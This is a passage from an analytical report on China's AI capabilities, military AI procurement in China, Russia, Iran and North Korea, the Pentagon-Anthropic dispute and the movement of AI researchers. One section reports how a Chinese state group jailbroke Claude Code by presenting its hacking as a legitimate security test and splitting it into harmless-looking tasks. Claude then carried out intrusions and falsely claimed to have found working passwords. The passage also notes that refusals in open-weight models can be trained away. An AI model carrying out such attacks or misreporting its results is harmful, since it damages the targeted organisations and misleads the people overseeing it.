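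The lag in China's public models makes a secret state lead less likely, because a state laboratory would draw on the same limited supply of chips and engineers as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The government also has good reason to share any breakthrough with these companies, because its plans for mass adoption depend on their models. But officials might value secrecy more. They could also reserve the best chips for the state laboratory, which would slow the private companies and produce the same public lag.

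### The American "Manhattan Project" proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the supplies they would need.

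*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a state project to build advanced AI might work, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience with an essay in June 2024.

The commission's evidence shows that China wants to lead the world in AI and spends heavily on chips, computing and research. The commission refers to "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, but doesn't identify a Chinese crash programme for AGI, secret or otherwise. Much of its evidence suggests that China was behind. Engineers and industry insiders had told The New York Times that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. The commission also warned that censorship might hold Chinese models back. CSET's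 *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony the commission had heard that year, covered investment and the institutions behind commercial AI in China.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, based it on caution about what America might not know. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said the country should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek's success that winter somewhat strengthened his argument, although DeepSeek was a known company that published its model, not a secret laboratory.

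Kuiken also said that the American project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, much as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme relied on contractors. A Chinese project could take the same form, perhaps as a confidential contract with DeepSeek or Alibaba, with no separate laboratory visible to satellites. State ownership would make such a contract easier to arrange, but DeepSeek's state shareholders aren't evidence that one exists.

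The recommendation "caused every AI policy researcher's phone to light up", according to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. Some China analysts rejected the reasoning behind it. The Wire China described American companies as the ones racing to AGI. Qian, writing about the wider fear of Chinese AI, argues that Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. Her criticism applies to much of the commission's evidence, because a government can announce a goal and build data centres without producing a frontier model.

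In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The assessment described a boom in Chinese generative AI and plans to use AI in surveillance, health care and weapons. It did not mention a secret laboratory building frontier models, though the agencies may know more than they publish.

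## What is known about military and intelligence AI in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea?

China's rules on testing AI do not cover its armed forces, and outsiders cannot test a military system the way they have tested DeepSeek's models. If a rival state uses AI without safety checks anywhere, its military is a likely place. The public evidence is most complete for China, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases, but this evidence shows what the PLA wants much more often than what it uses. Some of the best evidence on Russia comes from drones recovered in Ukraine. Iran's and North Korea's claims about military AI are very hard to check.

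### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation as three overlapping stages: mechanisation (modern machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI and related technologies). In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage, and China's 2019 defence white paper noted the PLA's growing interest in it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war and keeps its definitions deliberately vague.

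The PLA wants to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, and it hopes AI will quickly find those weak points in large amounts of data. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an article in the PLA's newspaper called the future form of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized".

### What the PLA tries to buy

Like other armies, the PLA publishes requests for proposals to attract bids from companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and focuses on command, surveillance, targeting and cyber operations. The table gives some examples.

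| Field | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| Command | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles; forecasts of social unrest from news and social media |
| Sea | Sonar software that recognises underwater targets; better homing for torpedoes |
| Space | Algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and notice when it changes |
| Psychological warfare | A library for making fake video and audio, with source material in at least ten languages; portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet |
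| Surveillance | Facial recognition that works on people wearing masks; robotic dogs |
| Cyber | Decoys that lure intruders; software that traces an attack to its origin |

Most of the budgets were small, and the PLA often wanted delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take the small budgets and short deadlines as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the researchers think Beijing is trying out what is already available and betting that small gains will add up.

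A six-month deadline leaves little time for testing, which is worrying for software that picks out targets. But an army can also use a trial purchase to learn whether a product works, and the study doesn't establish what tests the PLA runs before it gives a product to its troops.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the requests led to a working system that the PLA adopted. They had no access to classified requests, which probably cover the most sensitive systems. Their definition of AI also included virtual reality and data management, so the figure of 9,000 is a poor measure of how many AI weapons the PLA wants. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so it is hard for others to check how the researchers interpreted them.

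A companion CSET study of 2,857 contract award notices from the same two years identified 1,560 winners, 338 of which had won at least twice. Almost three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, or about three each. But 11 of the top 15 sellers were still traditional suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA had already found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010.

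The PLA gets much of its AI from the commercial market. This makes it harder for the United States to cut off the supply, because most of the newer sellers are not under American sanctions.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM in the PLA's notices

Some notices name models that anyone can download. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025), but it could not verify all the tenders it saw (Reuters, in BusinessWorld). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes a wider set of purchases and plans.

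The best-known product is the P60, a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco, which party officials promoted as an early example of what DeepSeek could do for the armed forces. Other projects in Chinese patents, papers and tenders include robotic dogs and drone swarms that recognise targets, according to The Decoder. OODA Loop's *How China Could Use DeepSeek for an Era of War* notes that the extent to which the PLA has deployed such systems is a state secret.

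Some claims about DeepSeek are too optimistic. The Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's study, describes the model as about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and so able to run on drones. But the full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a powerful server. A drone would have to run one of the much smaller models derived from it, which are less capable.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives published newer records in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in a cyber range, where personnel train on computer systems. A PLA unit in Anhui province had used the same two phrases in March 2025, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*,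 so the notices may concern one long-running project. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

They also found a request from October 2024 to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. The PLA has considered using Kimi and MiniMax models to write software on isolated networks, and AI to draft medical records, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Much of this is office work for which any large organisation might use a chatbot.

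The committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what anyone discussed. The committees' two Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which gives them a reason to stress military links.

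A PLA tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company helped the PLA, because a military unit can download the model's weights without asking. Like any other user, the unit can also train away the model's refusals. Chinese developers' safety work on their open models therefore does very little to restrain the PLA.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. They were hopeful about AI, but many did not trust it enough to use it in war. They feared that unreliable systems might kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops, or start or escalate a war. Some worried about "potentially catastrophic" escalation, including nuclear escalation.

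They also complained that the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Their complaint is the most direct evidence for the claim that the Chinese military lacks safety checks, because writers who criticise the PLA risk their careers. It is also evidence that some testing exists and that specialists want it to improve. However, the articles are old, and the writers may not have known about secret programmes.

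PLA writers repeatedly call for a human in the loop, meaning a person must take part in the system's decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. In that article, the analyst Josh Baughman concludes that the PLA wants to be the first to use generative AI widely in battle but will wait until it can fully trust the technology.

DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, drawing on the war in Ukraine, argue that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They cite Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, as an example. American analysts doubt that the Chinese Communist Party will let front-line officers make their own decisions.

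Probasco and colleagues think distrust of officers is one reason the PLA wants software to advise them. A party that doesn't trust a captain to open fire seems unlikely to let software do so, but an officer whose superiors have little faith in his judgement may find it hard to overrule the software's advice, even if the rules say he makes the decision.

### Has China promised to keep humans in control?

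In September 2024, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul backed a non-binding text that would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, GZERO Media reported. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout kept by The American Presidency Project.

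Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the United States and China had never before made a statement like their promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that he also said neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI; the promise was therefore easy to make.

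The joint statement was also narrow, mentioning only the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy at the time required a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" such decisions, according to Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Under the joint statement, AI could still interpret radar data and give a leader a false warning of incoming missiles. In The Washington Times (2025), the China specialist Larry Wortzel contrasts the nuclear promise with the PLA's push for autonomous systems in ordinary combat. He warns that in a crisis an adversary might misjudge which Chinese forces humans control.

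The statement has no end date and no provision for inspection, so it formally stands until one government withdraws it. Trump and Xi also held talks in 2026, and in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even in Bessent's version, a single drone that chose its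 own target might not count as a major action.

China's formal position on autonomous weapons also rules out hardly any weapon that an army would want. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, which included being impossible to switch off and killing indiscriminately.

### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022. Unlike the PLA, Russian forces have had years of large-scale war to try out AI, mainly in drones. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can follow a target by itself is more likely to hit it.

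In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a description of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone's computer was a Chinese-made unit built around the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module sold for robots and similar machines. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons, but it had the hardware to examine. That examination is good evidence of the drone's components, but weaker evidence of how accurately its software identifies targets or how often Russian crews use it to select them.

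The V2U's computer is one example of Russia's dependence on foreign AI chips. Russia cannot make advanced ones itself, and Western export controls since 2022 have forced it to buy them through intermediaries. A drone needs only one small module, which is easy to smuggle, but training a frontier model takes thousands of much larger chips.

Russia has its own language models, including GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen, which saved the bank the cost of training a model from scratch. Little is publicly known about which language models the Russian armed forces use or how they test them.

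### Iran and North Korea

Iranian commanders have claimed to use AI in missiles and drones, but they have published little that outsiders could check. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform that was meant to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the internet. Researchers at Sharif University of Technology helped develop it. The European Union has had sanctions on the university since 2012 over its links to the military, so civilian and military research are hard to separate in Iran too.

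North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim found that North Korean scientists had published on topics ranging from nuclear reactor safety to war games, and that some had worked with scholars in China. The war-game study used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to simulate combat. In 2025, Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI. Photographs of such a test show that the drone flies and explodes, but not whether AI guided it.

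Limited hardware makes it very unlikely that Iran or North Korea could build its own frontier model. On the assumptions used earlier for Chinese models, training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 1,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. A country with 100 such chips would need more than three years. However, it could run a downloaded model on a single server and adapt it with a few more, so using another developer's model for military purposes would be quite easy.

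### State hackers and American models

American AI companies can see how customers use their services, and since 2024 they have published reports on users they link to foreign governments. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described five such groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group had used the models to look up satellite communications and radar, while the Iranian and North Korean groups had asked for help with code and phishing messages. OpenAI judged that its models gave the groups only limited extra help.

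Google reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models, and Google saw little use by Russian groups. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for the regime. Some of these workers apparently could not have done the jobs without Claude.

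Anthropic disclosed a more serious case in November 2025. It said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans stepping in at a few key decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded.

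Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too few technical details for others to confirm the account. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report, which advertised the power of its model and the company's watchfulness.

Chinese spies may have used Claude in 2025 because Chinese models were not good enough for this kind of work. But hackers may also choose a popular American tool because its traffic attracts less attention, or because they already know it. The evidence from 2025 is also quickly going out of date. By July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself.

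The reports also cover only what companies can see on their own services, so OpenAI cannot see a spy agency that runs Qwen on its own computers. Google suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Gemini to avoid being seen. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face and ran the commands it received in reply. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group from Russian military intelligence. If that is right, the Russian hackers used a Chinese model hosted by an American company, which suggests that they choose whatever is convenient.

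We can learn little from this about the models that armies run on closed networks, but it suggests that hackers working for these four states had no secret model so much better than the public ones that they could stop using public models.

### How do American military rules compare?

The United States has published more detailed rules on autonomous weapons than any of the four countries. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Because China's published rules are less detailed, outsiders cannot tell which officials, if any, have to approve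 a Chinese autonomous weapon.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a military AI strategy that put speed first. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports the strategy's prediction that military AI will remain a race in which "speed wins". The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows down AI. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive some of the directive's testing rules, although there is no public sign that it has done so.

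The dispute with Anthropic broke out weeks later over the Pentagon's wish to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". According to Rosen, a specialist in technology policy at Oxford, Amodei insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused the company of arrogance, according to Common Dreams. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

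A Pentagon memo of 6 March told commanders to remove the models from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. In April a federal court refused to lift the label, and in May leading AI companies agreed to provide their models for classified work, according to press reports cited in the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

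The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military AI and that suppliers should not add their own. That is a reasonable view of who should control an army, but the law leaves a lot open, and Warren notes in her letter that the department regularly buys huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. Anthropic's terms would have been an extra check. The PLA faces no such dispute when it downloads DeepSeek, because the licence allows almost any use.

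In the American dispute, a company publicly refused the military's terms, a court heard the case and a senator demanded answers. It would be very hard for a Chinese company to refuse the PLA in public, or for a Chinese journalist to report such a refusal. Chinese scholars have followed the American argument closely. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the US military much as American analysts describe the PLA, as determined to move at Silicon Valley's pace, with the question of limits becoming more pressing as it does so.

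### Is the military where "no safety checks" is most plausible?

The claim that rival states build AI without safety checks is more plausible for military AI than for Chinese chatbots. A PLA targeting system doesn't need a civilian regulator's approval, foreign laboratories can't test it, and the PLA's own specialists have called its testing inadequate. Russia may have even more reason to take shortcuts, because it is at war and its attack drones are cheap and expendable.

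Armies have their own reasons to test weapons. Commanders want missiles that hit the right ship and drones that don't attack their own troops, and the Chinese Communist Party particularly wants forces that obey it. These motives lead to checks on reliability and control. They do much less to protect civilians in the target area or to stop software on two sides from escalating a crisis faster than leaders can follow. An army could therefore test its systems thoroughly and still neglect these dangers, which matter most to everyone else.

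Careless military use is also not evidence about how China develops frontier models, because most of the known PLA purchases are small tools or copies of models that companies trained for the public. If the PLA tests them badly, that doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba did before release. It is fairer to compare the PLA with the Pentagon, which has stronger written rules and far more outside scrutiny, but which also gave a board the power to waive many of its requirements to move faster.

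## Where do the researchers in leading AI labs come from, and where do they go?

Many researchers in American AI laboratories took their first degrees in China, as did most researchers at DeepSeek. In the largest recent study, more than half of the leading researchers had a first degree from China, and over two-thirds of those now work there. Most of the Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 have stayed, but a smaller share of newer graduates seems to be following them.

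### How the studies count researchers

Most of the statistics describe authors of papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains the usual method, which the think tank used for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Its analysts took a random sample of papers and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They recorded where each person earned a first degree, went to graduate school, and worked or studied at the time. They recorded the country of the workplace separately from that of the employer's headquarters, so someone in Tencent's American office counted as working in the United States for a Chinese company.

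These studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so a "Chinese-origin" researcher is anyone with a first degree from a university in China, whatever their nationality. This method misses some people whom most readers would call Chinese. Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Hunan province but studied at Harvard, according to Zhang (2025), so he would probably count as American. Journalists often confuse where researchers took their first degree with their nationality. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese report, describes 35 per cent of authors at American institutions as Chinese, but the figure is the share with a first degree from China.

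MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China revived its series in September 2026 with *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). *The two-horse AI talent race* (Hindustan Times) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference, and that Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors. They took the career histories from OpenReview, the website through which authors submit their papers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that researchers enter these histories themselves, and that Ma and Yang processed them with AI tools and had people check the results.

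With so many authors, chance could shift the main percentages by only about one point. But the sample leaves out people without a full OpenReview profile, so it isn't random. If Chinese authors fill in their profiles more carefully than American ones, the study will overstate China's share.

An independent count helps to check this. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The table compares the two counts with earlier years. The 2019 figures are MacroPolo's, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

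| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 3,153 | 10,280 | almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| Now in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Now in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese-origin researchers now in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

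The two counts for 2025 differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who took a first degree in China, which is probably more than chance would produce. Incomplete profiles may explain part of the gap. The counts are close on how many of those authors now work in China, and both show more of them working there than in the United States.

### What changed

China overtook the United States because its universities trained a larger share of the authors and more of them worked in China. Each factor accounts for about half of the change. If the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China had stayed at 57 per cent, China would have employed about 34 per cent of all authors in 2025, instead of 41.

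Ma attributes the change to both push and pull factors. He said China has built a "formidable" industry around companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026). Carnegie also points to tighter American visa rules. The Economist mentions the Qiming Plan, a Chinese recruitment programme that offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing.

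Hindustan Times reports that about 97 per cent of the authors working in China took their first degree there, but only 34 per cent of those working in the United States took theirs in America. The United States keeps 89 per cent of the people it trains, a higher share than China, but it trains far fewer people than China does. Only a tenth of the authors with an Indian first degree still work in India.

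Carnegie also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. The US figure matches the difference between the roughly 3,515 authors who worked in the United States and the 1,369 who had taken their first degree there. It therefore covers every move these people had made since university, some of them decades ago, not just moves in 2025.

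The term "elite" also now covers many more people. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and four times as many in 2025. A doctoral student who helped with one paper counts as much as the scientist who runs the laboratory, though Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field.

### Two figures that mislead

Carnegie puts the balance of talent between the United States and China at 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022, meaning that there are 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. Some news reports have interpreted this ratio differently. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, only one "made the reverse move" to China, which a reader would naturally take to mean that hardly anyone goes back.

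The ratio leaves out people who return to their home country. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China. In a study like this he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, so he would appear on neither side of the ratio. The 69 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers who work at home therefore includes both people who never left and people who returned.

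The ratio also depends on very few people. If about 35 per cent of authors working in the United States have a Chinese first degree, as The Economist found, Carnegie's sample would include about 1,200 of them and only about 40 American-origin researchers in China. A similar calculation for 2022 gives about ten American-origin researchers in China. With numbers that small, the ratio's fall from 46 to 30 could easily be chance.

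The Economist found that in 2019, 12 per cent of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad had gone back to China. By 2025 the share was 28 per cent.

The other misleading figures appear on a website that uses the MacroPolo name. Its page has the same title as the original study, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, and is labelled version 3.0. It puts 72 per cent of China-educated researchers in the United States and 11 per cent in China, which contradicts Carnegie's figure of 69 per cent for China.

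Carnegie's figures are the ones to use, because those on the website are unreliable. The page carries the name of a think tank that has closed. It puts the share of Chinese-educated researchers staying in China in 2019 at 16 per cent, while the original data give 37 per cent. It also claims to have identified every author at three conferences, which together accepted more than 9,000 papers, yet it counts only 4,622 researchers. NeurIPS alone had more than twice that many authors in 2022.

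### Do Chinese researchers stay in America?

Measuring how many researchers leave requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample and looked up where they were working in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

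Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those in companies worked for one of seven big technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

A sample of 100 people gives only a rough estimate. If they were drawn at random from all Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019, the true share who stayed would probably be between 79 and 92 per cent, and the share who went to Chinese institutions between 6 and 17 per cent (95 per cent confidence intervals). The real uncertainty is a little greater, because co-authors of the same paper often have similar careers.

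The result is still good evidence that Chinese researchers were not leaving America in large numbers during those six years. About 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates in earlier decades also remained long term, so the share who stay seems to have changed little. But the number who left doesn't show how much each of them mattered. Of the ten who left, two founded companies, including Moonshot, two took leading jobs at technology giants, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

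A high stay rate is compatible with a shrinking flow of new arrivals, because it covers only people who have already come. In the 2019 sample, 56 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers worked or studied at American institutions. Combining Carnegie's counts with The Economist's 35 per cent gives a rough estimate of about 21 per cent for 2025. If 87 per cent of those who came stayed in both cases, America would keep about 49 of every 100 Chinese-origin researchers at the 2019 share and about 18 at the 2025 share.

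Yet the share of researchers working in the United States who are of Chinese origin has risen four percentage points since 2022, according to Carnegie. American institutions attract a smaller fraction of Chinese-origin researchers than before, but that group is now much larger, and the share of authors with an American first degree has fallen. If Carnegie's samples represent the whole conference, the number of Chinese-origin researchers outside China also grew, from about 1,900 in 2022 to about 4,600 in 2025, mostly because the conference nearly tripled in size.

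As IANS notes, these figures may not yet reflect the latest American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study years earlier. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers around them stayed in America and 30 per cent went back to China. This is one student's impression, but it describes a younger group than the one Sheehan and Zhuang followed.

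### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek lists its staff on its technical papers, so outsiders can study who works at a leading Chinese laboratory. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published their update covering two more DeepSeek papers in June 2026.

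| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have never worked or studied outside China, as far as the catalogue shows. A company close to the frontier can therefore recruit most of its staff at home. These authors were more experienced than early press reports suggested. In the 2025 study, the median DeepSeek author had fewer citations than the median author on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (249 against 338), but a slightly higher h-index, which measures how many of a person's papers others cite often.

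The word "researchers" describes these people only loosely. The DeepSeek-V3 paper credits 148 researchers and engineers, but also 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff.

Most of the 49 researchers with an American connection had spent only a year in the United States. In the 2026 update, 70 per cent of the researchers with international careers had ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers but fails to retain them. The data cannot support that conclusion, because everyone in the sample had worked on papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Someone who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would be very unlikely to appear in the sample.

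The study doesn't conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because they started with people in America and counted how many left, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked with DeepSeek and looked at their past careers. If ten of every hundred Chinese researchers in America left and all ten joined DeepSeek, all of DeepSeek's American-trained authors would be returnees, even though 90 per cent of the researchers had stayed in America.

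The OpenAlex catalogue may also be unreliable. It lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working for Boston Children's Hospital and the American branch of Otsuka, a drug company, and others as having past ties to Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. These look like other people with the same names, since many Chinese names become identical when written in Latin letters.

The results for DeepSeek's core group raise the same doubt. Thirty-one people appear on all five of the early papers and 31 on all seven, so these should be the same people. In 2025 the catalogue showed that 14 of them had never left Chinese institutions. A year later it showed ten, but the group had kept writing papers for DeepSeek in the meantime, so the difference probably came from a change in the catalogue.

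Confusing DeepSeek's researchers with other people who share their names would make the staff look more international and more widely cited than they are. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. DeepSeek's staff may therefore be even more home-grown than Zegart and Johnston's figures suggest.

### Inside the American laboratories

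American companies don't routinely publish where their researchers studied, so the evidence comes from staff lists, leaks and the biographies of founders.

Meta's superintelligence laboratory is the best-known case. When Mark Zuckerberg announced it in June 2025, he named 11 new researchers. The New York Times, citing his memo, reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven came from China. A leaked list of the laboratory's researchers described half as being from China, according to The Economist. Meta hired a small group of people with very rare skills, so these shares may not apply to the rest of the company.

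The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, compared with the 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who have a Chinese first degree. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff, who are probably less likely to have studied in China. But even if 150 of them did no research and none of those had a Chinese degree, the share among the remaining staff would be about 22 per cent, which is still lower than the NeurIPS figure.

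The Economist didn't count the staff of Anthropic or Google. In the conference data, Google ranked first in 2022 among the institutions where NeurIPS authors worked. It is also one of the seven firms that employ more than half of the company researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group.

Immigrants have also founded American AI companies. Zhang reported in March 2025 that five of xAI's 12 founders were of Chinese descent. At least two of them, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai, had studied at universities in China before going to Toronto and Carnegie Mellon. Three of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who stayed in America had founded start-ups there.

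Some researchers leave American labs for Chinese ones. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent, according to KrASIA. Chinese companies including Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS 2025 to attract people like him. Early-career researchers who had returned to China or moved back and forth told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours at Chinese companies. Some still thought America was the better place to do research.

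### What conference papers miss

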